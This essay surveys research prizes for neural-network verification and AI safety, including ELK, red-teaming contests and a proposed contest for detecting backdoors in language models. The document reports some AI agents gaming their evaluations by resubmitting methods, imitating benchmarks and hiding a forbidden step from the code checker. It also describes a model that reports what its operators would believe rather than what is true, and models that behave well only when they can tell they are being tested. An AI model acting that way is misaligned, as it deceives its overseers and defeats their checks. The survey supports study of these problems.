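A typical VNN-COMP task starts with a picture that a network labels correctly. The verifier has to prove that the label stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a small amount. There are too many altered versions of the picture to test each one, so the leading tools calculate limits on what each part of the network can output.

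For example, a tiny network might take a number $x$ between −1 and 1, compute $a = \max(0, x)$ and $b = \max(0, -x)$, and output $a + b$. The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Both $a$ and $b$ can reach 1, so bounding them separately gives a limit of 2 on their sum, which is too high to prove the claim. The verifier then splits the range at zero. If $x$ is negative, $a$ is 0 and $b$ is at most 1, and if $x$ is positive, the reverse is true. The output is therefore at most 1 in each half, which completes the proof. Each split can double the number of cases, so with 50 units like these, a verifier might have to consider $2^{50}$, or about a quadrillion.

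*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that thirteen tools competed that year. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) records seven the year before, after one of the eight teams withdrew. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. Its results on four sets of tasks suggest that a network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to check.

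| Network | Parameters | Tasks the winner settled |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 36 of 45, all by finding a fault |
| Image classifier (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

The largest network, an image classifier, had 138 million parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. But some of its tasks allowed only one pixel to change, so there was much less to prove. The transformers were about 2,000 times smaller, and the winner could not settle more than a third of their tasks. Large language models are also transformers. One of them, GPT-3 from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many as the image classifier.

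The proofs also usually assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes 912 tasks for checking the code that runs, in a format that SV-COMP tools can read. The largest networks in these tasks have 170,000 parameters.

The collision-avoidance networks give the best evidence of progress, because researchers have used the same tasks since 2017. At first, some tasks took days and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 tasks within the limit of 116 seconds each. Faster chips explain part of the gain, and research grants paid for much of the rest. The contest contributed by making everyone work on the same tasks, so that others could see which methods were worth copying.

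Copying has also become easier. Second place in 2026 went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months by directing Claude Code. It settled only 56 fewer tasks than the winner and had no penalties. One of the researchers, Stanley Bak, also helps run the contest. Members of the two leading teams had proposed ten of the 24 sets of tasks in the main track, so those sets may suit their tools.

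NeuralSAT settled 89 per cent of the tasks in one set about classifying sentences, but penalties for 86 wrong or unsupported answers reduced its score to zero. However, the organisers often do not know the right answer, and in those cases a false proof draws no penalty unless a rival finds a counterexample, which is an input that breaks the property.

ACT, a tool that came tenth overall, got full marks on the transformer tasks by claiming proofs for all 200, while the winner claimed 123. ACT may have a better method for transformers, but some of its proofs may also be wrong. Rival tools were unlikely to expose any errors, because the people who set the tasks had removed those where a standard search found a counterexample. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is to fix this by requiring proofs that another program can check.

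### A test, an opponent and a buyer

The AES contest had three features that the other contests only partly shared. Cryptographers could test a cipher's security by attacking weakened versions of it. Competing teams gained by finding faults in each other's ciphers. Federal agencies needed the winning cipher, so companies had a reason to build it into their products.

The Guggenheim contest had good tests but no buyer, and its winner had almost no sales. The oil prize had a test and probable buyers, but nobody stood to gain by pointing out that the sea differs from a test tank. The verification contests have tests and opponents, and they have produced steady technical progress, but few customers yet insist on a proof. Opponents therefore seem to matter most for making a result trustworthy, and buyers for getting it used, though four cases are too few to be sure. AES also had the advantage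 that copying a cipher costs almost nothing, while a manufacturer has to pay for slots and flaps on every aircraft.

Aviation companies may become buyers of verified networks. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, contributed a set of tasks to VNN-COMP because aviation authorities demand strong evidence before they approve safety-critical software. If those authorities began to accept proofs produced by verifiers, the tools could save their users money.

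The authorities would have to choose carefully which property manufacturers must prove, though. A proof that small changes to a picture never alter its label does not show that the system can handle fog, or a runway that looks unlike any in the training data. A manufacturer that needed only that proof for approval would have little reason to look for other faults.

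## Prizes for AI alignment, robustness and interpretability

Prizes for AI safety research have mostly been small and privately sponsored. They cover three overlapping fields. Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, robustness research tries to stop them from misbehaving under attack, and interpretability research tries to explain how they produce their outputs. Progress in these fields is often much harder to measure than a vehicle's time in a race.

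### The AI Alignment Prize

The AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019, paid for written work on alignment. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev organised it with money from the researcher Paul Christiano. The first round drew over 40 entries, far more than the three had hoped for, and they tripled the planned prize money to $15,000. Participation fell sharply after that round.

| Round | Entries | Prizes | Money paid | Average per entry |
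|---|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2017 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| January–March 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| April–June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| July–December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The numbers of entries and prizes come from LessWrong, the discussion site where the organisers announced the results. LessWrong gives the total paid as $50,000, but the amounts it lists for the four rounds add up to $60,000.

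In the basic contest model, a fall in entries should correct itself, because each remaining entrant can expect more money. Here the average payment per entry rose fivefold and people still stayed away, so they had probably not been entering for the money. LessWrong's account mentions a lack of prestige, and Slepnev thought the novelty had worn off. Some readers said they had lost interest because the winners tended to be established researchers who would have done the work anyway.

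The list of winners mostly supports them. Scott Garrabrant, who won the first round, already worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment research group. His entry classified what can go wrong when a system optimises a stand-in for its real goal. In the second round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave first prize to an academic paper by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter. Alexander Turner, who won in both later rounds, was new to the field, but he had developed his first winning idea partly for an application to a research centre.

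Vanessa Kosoy is the clearest exception. She won the third round with an essay on her research agenda, and said that without the prize she would probably have written it much later or not at all. Even in her case, the research was already under way, and the prize brought forward only her explanation of it.

Two pieces of winning work, Garrabrant's classification and Turner's later method for limiting an AI system's side effects, led to published papers that other researchers have built on. But the contest mostly worked like a recognition prize that people had to apply for.

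### Eliciting latent knowledge

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit Christiano had founded, offered prizes for a more specific problem. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and its operators can see the room only through a camera. A thief takes the diamond and leaves a photograph of it in front of the lens. The system may have inferred that the diamond is gone, but the operators would reward it for answering that the diamond is safe, because that answer looks right to them.

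Training of this kind could teach the system either to report what it has worked out or to give the answer its operators would believe. Both behaviors produce the same answers in every case the operators can check. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of finding a training method that reliably teaches the system to report what it has worked out.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for a training strategy that could handle every counterexample ARC had described so far, so an entrant won by forcing ARC to think of a new one. This standard is clearer than "good work on alignment", although ARC still had to decide whether an old counterexample applied.

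ARC judged 30 proposals in the first batch and paid $70,000 for the best of them, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. It eventually received 197 proposals. Its *ELK prize results* reports 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. The 32 prize winners received $250,000 of this, not the whole sum as LessWrong's summary suggests. All the prizes were well below the $50,000 maximum.

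Several entries contained tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered. ARC said it had underestimated how similar the proposals would be. Such similarity limits the benefit of a large contest, which depends on entrants trying different approaches.

Nobody solved the problem. *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, a later paper by the Alignment Research Center, addressed an open problem that had become central to the organization's approach.

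ARC also hoped that entrants would learn how it thought about alignment, and the contest probably did better at this. Holden Karnofsky, a member of ARC's board, spent 20 to 30 hours on proposals that would have earned $15,000 if he had been eligible. He didn't think he had made much progress on alignment but felt he understood the problem. Jacob Hilton, who won money in the first batch, later joined ARC, though he was already working at OpenAI.

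### Paying for tests and failures

The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 was a contest to find tasks on which language models get worse as they get larger. Such a task could be a warning that training encourages behaviour people don't want. One winning task was to redefine π as 462 and then give its first digit. Larger models were more likely to answer 3 instead of 4. Another was to write a famous saying with an unusual last word, and larger models more often gave the usual one.

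The organisers received over 80 submissions and awarded 11 third prizes. They gave no first or second prizes and kept most of the $250,000 in prize money, because no entry revealed a robust problem of major long-term importance.

Later results supported this caution. Jason Wei and colleagues at Google tried the 11 winning tasks on models trained with up to five times as much computing as those in the contest. Performance still got steadily worse with size on only four tasks. On six others it fell and then recovered, and on the last it improved. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had reversed the decline on one of the winning tasks, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by how it happened to turn out. The contest had found new failures, but many of them did not persist as models developed.

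SafeBench awarded prizes for benchmarks, which are standard tests that anyone can run on a model. In April 2025 its organiser, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, divided $250,000 among eight benchmarks. Two of the three top prizes went to Cybench, which measures hacking ability, and AgentDojo, which measures how well AI agents resist manipulation during tasks.

Both benchmarks were in serious use before they won. The US government's AI Safety Institute used AgentDojo in January 2025, and Anthropic published its models' Cybench results in February. The contest opened before either benchmark came out, so the chance of a prize may have encouraged their authors. But researchers also get academic credit for a popular benchmark, and the early adoption suggests these two would have done well without an award.

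Amazon's contest was for finished systems. Five university teams built safe coding assistants from the same model, and five others built programs to attack them (Sahai, Goyal and colleagues, 2025, *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*). The attackers tried to get the assistants to write insecure code or help with cyberattacks. In each tournament, every attacker had 200 conversations with every assistant, for a total of 5,000. Software checked the code for known weaknesses, and if it found none, three security experts voted on whether the assistant had helped with something malicious.

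A defender could have won by refusing every request, so the organisers also tested whether the assistants were still useful and sharply reduced the scores of those that weren't. Attackers got less credit for repeating the same trick. The teams did not know which opponent they were facing, which discouraged them from preparing for one rival's weaknesses.

To save the experts' time, the organisers counted any code written in response to a malicious request as a successful attack, even if the code was harmless. This made the scores less informative, because they reflected both whether an assistant recognised bad intentions and whether it wrote harmful code.

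Amazon gave each of the ten teams $250,000 in advance and offered $700,000 in prizes, so most of its money was effectively a grant. Sahai and colleagues, who work for Amazon, credit the teams with new methods of safety training and new safeguards around the model. They have a stake in that judgment, but the winning defenders, from the University of Illinois, published their method and code. It is less clear whether commercial coding assistants have adopted any of the teams' work.

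### How well do experts agree?

Research prizes need judges to decide which work deserves to win. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how far experts agree about proposals for AI safety research. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals that an AI model had written. Four of them scored each proposal, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

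In the main result, experts agreed on the better of two proposals an estimated 77 per cent of the time for 92 pairs that the study selected because the choice seemed clear. In each pair, one researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Across all the original judgements, agreement was only 53 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

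Discussion alone did not help. Across all levels of confidence, agreement afterwards was 49 per cent. It reached 68 per cent when the researchers felt strongly confident in their judgements, but Baig and colleagues had only 65 such comparisons out of 353. A prize jury can't restrict itself to these easy cases, since the best entries are often close.

A simple model gives an idea of how many judges a contest would need. Suppose one proposal really is better and each judge independently picks it with probability $q$. Two judges will then agree with probability

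$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

If two judges agree 77 per cent of the time, each is right about 87 per cent of the time, but if they agree 53 per cent of the time, each is right only 62 per cent. The majority of a three-person jury would then be right 68 per cent of the time, and a sponsor would need about 27 judges to get the right answer nine times out of ten. If the true rate of agreement is 50 per cent, which the study can't rule out, extra judges would not help.

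Finished research may be easier to judge than a proposal, because judges can look at results. More experienced judges might also agree more often. AI models were not reliable judges in August 2026. The best model that Baig and colleagues tested matched the experts' choices on 60 per cent of the 92 pairs, and the others did no better than chance.

### Competing on a score

Progress on some safety problems can be measured with existing benchmarks, so it needs no jury. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents compete to reduce ten problems of this kind, including deception, invented claims and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each problem, five agents spent up to 48 hours proposing ways to train a small language model. A leaderboard ranked their methods, and the agents could copy each other's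 code, which rivals for a cash prize would probably not allow.

Each method faced three to five benchmarks. On each one, the researchers measured $c$, the share of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that the method had closed. They then combined the $k$ results as a geometric mean:

$$G = (c_1 c_2 \cdots c_k)^{1/k}$$

A method that closes 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third has an ordinary average of 63 per cent but a $G$ of only 43 per cent. It loses to a method that closes 60 per cent on all three, which has a $G$ of 60 per cent. Scoring by $G$ therefore reduces the multitask problem, in which contestants neglect whatever earns them little. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and they kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

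On all ten failures, the top-ranked method improved on the original model's result on the hidden benchmark. The researchers also collected ideas for seven of the failures from 28 experienced people, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. That comparison favours the agents because the humans could not test and revise their ideas, while each winning agent method was the best of roughly 150 attempts and probably benefited from some luck.

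Still, an agent cost only about $4 an hour, so running five of them for 48 hours cost less than $1,000, plus the cost of the computers for training. A sponsor that already has a good metric may therefore not need to offer a prize for improving results on it, and might do better to pay for new and better metrics, as SafeBench did.

Chen and colleagues detected cheating in about 38 of 1,601 agent runs (2.4 per cent). Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to get a better result by chance. Others built training data to imitate a benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the program that checked their code. Human teams competing for a large prize would have similar temptations.

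Good scoring methods exist mainly for failures researchers already understand. For example, no benchmark settles whether a method solves eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), because the problem concerns cases where people can't tell whether a model's answer is honest.

### Two bills in Congress

Two U.S. Senate bills would put federal prize money into this field. The *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* would require safety contests but is vague about how they would be judged. The *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* would make safety optional, though it would require measurable goals.

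| | Reliable AI Research Act | AI Grand Challenges Act |
|---|---|---|
| Bill numbers | S. 3336 | S. 3809 and H.R. 7434 |
| Introduced | 3 December 2025 | 9 February 2026 |
| Agency in charge | Department of Homeland Security | National Science Foundation |
| Safety contests | At least one on interpretability and one on robustness | Possible under one of 16 categories |
| Basis for judging | General principles, practical value and, for interpretability, likely effect on standards | Targets, success metrics and validation protocols, published in advance |
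| Money | $10 million authorised over five years | No total; at least $1 million for each winner |

Senators Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the first bill. It would direct Homeland Security to consider how far an entry advances "broadly applicable principles", the kind of judgement on which the TASTE researchers often disagreed. The department could still write stricter rules. For instance, the bill allows it to include a red-teaming phase, in which people attack a system to find its flaws.

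In *Senators Hassan, Banks Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Increase AI Security*, from Senator Hassan's office, the sponsors present the $10 million as some of the first significant federal funding for the basic science of AI security. But the bill relies on the 2010 prize law, so Homeland Security could miss the 270-day deadline for starting the contests simply because Congress had not yet appropriated the prize money.

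The same law's nationality rule would have barred the Belgian designers of the AES cipher from winning a cash prize. The bill also requires a report to Congress on what the contests contributed to the two fields, but the report doesn't have to consider whether the research would have happened anyway.

The AI Grand Challenges Act would make it easier to tell whether an entry had succeeded. But it would require only one contest, on cancer, with at least $10 million for each winner. Safety, robustness and interpretability share the last of its 16 categories with privacy, bias and several other topics, so the National Science Foundation could comply with it without holding a safety contest.

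The office of Senator Booker, the lead sponsor, argues that prizes are cost-effective because they "pay only for success". This leaves out the cost of running the competitions. DARPA spent nearly four times as much on running its 2005 race as it paid the winner.

Neither bill has made much progress. S. 3336 was still in committee in early September 2026, according to Policy Soup's tracking page, *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025*, and so was H.R. 7434. AIP's *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* lists no action on the Senate version after its introduction. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

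The House Science Committee approved a group of AI bills in June 2026, including one by Representative Jay Obernolte to give the government's AI testing centre a permanent legal basis, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). None of the bills it lists was about prizes. Obernolte and Representative Ted Lieu, the two House sponsors of H.R. 7434, have also included a section on AI prizes in a much broader bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026).

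### Other governments

Britain has mainly used grants. The government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) says its Alignment Project has £27 million from public and private partners. The project received over 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and has announced its first 60 grantees. ELK received about a quarter as many applications, but it offered far less money and researchers had to finance the work themselves.

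In 2025 the British institute also helped sponsor a contest by the security company Gray Swan, in which people competed for $171,800 by trying to make AI agents break their rules. They made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded. In late 2024 Singapore's government held a challenge in which people from nine Asian countries looked for cultural bias in language models. Both events were good at finding faults, but neither paid anyone to fix them.

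### A prize for detecting hidden faults

Suppose a government wants a program that can detect a hidden fault in a language model. A hidden fault here is a harmful behaviour that somebody has planted and that ordinary tests don't reveal. There are precedents for such a contest. TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme, has tested detection programs on secret sets of models, and the Trojan Detection Challenge offered prizes in 2022 and 2023. A simple version might have these rules:

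1. The sponsor pays ten opposing teams $50,000 each. Every team builds 20 models with a hidden fault and 20 clean ones, and earns another $2,000 for each faulty model that the best entry misses.
2. The builders must prove to the sponsor that each fault is real and harmful. The faulty models must also pass ordinary safety tests.
3. The clean models go through the same amount of extra training as the faulty ones, but on harmless material.
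4. Entrants practise on a separate set of models and never see the 400 test models.
5. Each entrant submits one program, once. The sponsor runs it for an hour on each test model, and the program labels the model "faulty" or "clean".
6. The sponsor disqualifies any program that raises more than four false alarms on the 200 clean models.
7. The $1 million prize goes to the program that finds the most faulty models. It must find at least 160 of the 200, including at least ten from each team.

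Without the sixth rule, a program could find every fault by calling all 400 models faulty. The limit of four false alarms also takes chance into account. A program with a true false-alarm rate of 5 per cent would have less than a 3 per cent chance of staying within the limit, while one with a rate of 1 per cent would have a 95 per cent chance.

Entrants could get around this limit by making enough attempts. If the sponsor allowed 50 attempts, each on new models, the program with the 5 per cent rate would have a 74 per cent chance of passing at least once. If every attempt used the same models, entrants could gradually work out the answers from their scores. The sponsor would also need to stop one group from entering under many names.

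A program might win without learning anything about faults. If only the faulty models had received extra training, it could look for signs of that training. The third rule prevents this, but other clues might remain, such as differences in how a team saved its two kinds of model. The sponsor should therefore put all the files in the same format and check beforehand whether simple programs can tell the two groups apart by such clues.

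Bribery is a more serious risk. A program that found 150 faulty models, 15 from each team, would reach 155 if one opposing team secretly identified its faulty models, and the required 160 if a second team did the same. Each team would give up at most $10,000 in bonuses, so an entrant hoping for $1 million could easily afford to pay them. Keeping the opponents' names secret until after the contest would help, and the sponsor could also hire more teams so that each one knew fewer of the answers.

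The sponsor could also require each program to demonstrate the faults it reports. That would rule out lucky guesses and make the results easier to trust, as witnesses do in the software verification contest. But it would exclude a program that detects a fault inside a model without finding what triggers it, even though such a program might still give a useful warning.

Even a detector that won fairly might be of limited use in practice. Suppose it finds 80 per cent of faulty models, has a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and checks 10,000 models, of which ten are faulty. It will find eight of the ten but also raise about 100 false alarms, so only about 7 per cent of its warnings will be right. Someone would have to investigate every warning, and two faulty models would still get through. In the contest, half the models were faulty, which made the warnings look far more reliable.

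Winning would also not show that the program can detect faults that nobody planted. A model may pick up a bad habit by accident during training, or behave well only when it can tell that someone is testing it. These faults might leave different traces inside the model from planted ones, or none that the program can detect. Success on small test models would not guarantee success on the largest commercial ones either.

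Finally, the people who built the test models had not seen the winning program. Once it is public, someone who wants to hide a fault can keep changing a model until the program misses it. The sponsor could therefore pay half the prize at once and the other half a year later, if the program still finds 80 per cent of the faults in models that new opponents build after studying it. A second group of ten teams would cost another $500,000 plus bonuses, and the $10 million in S. 3336 could cover both rounds.
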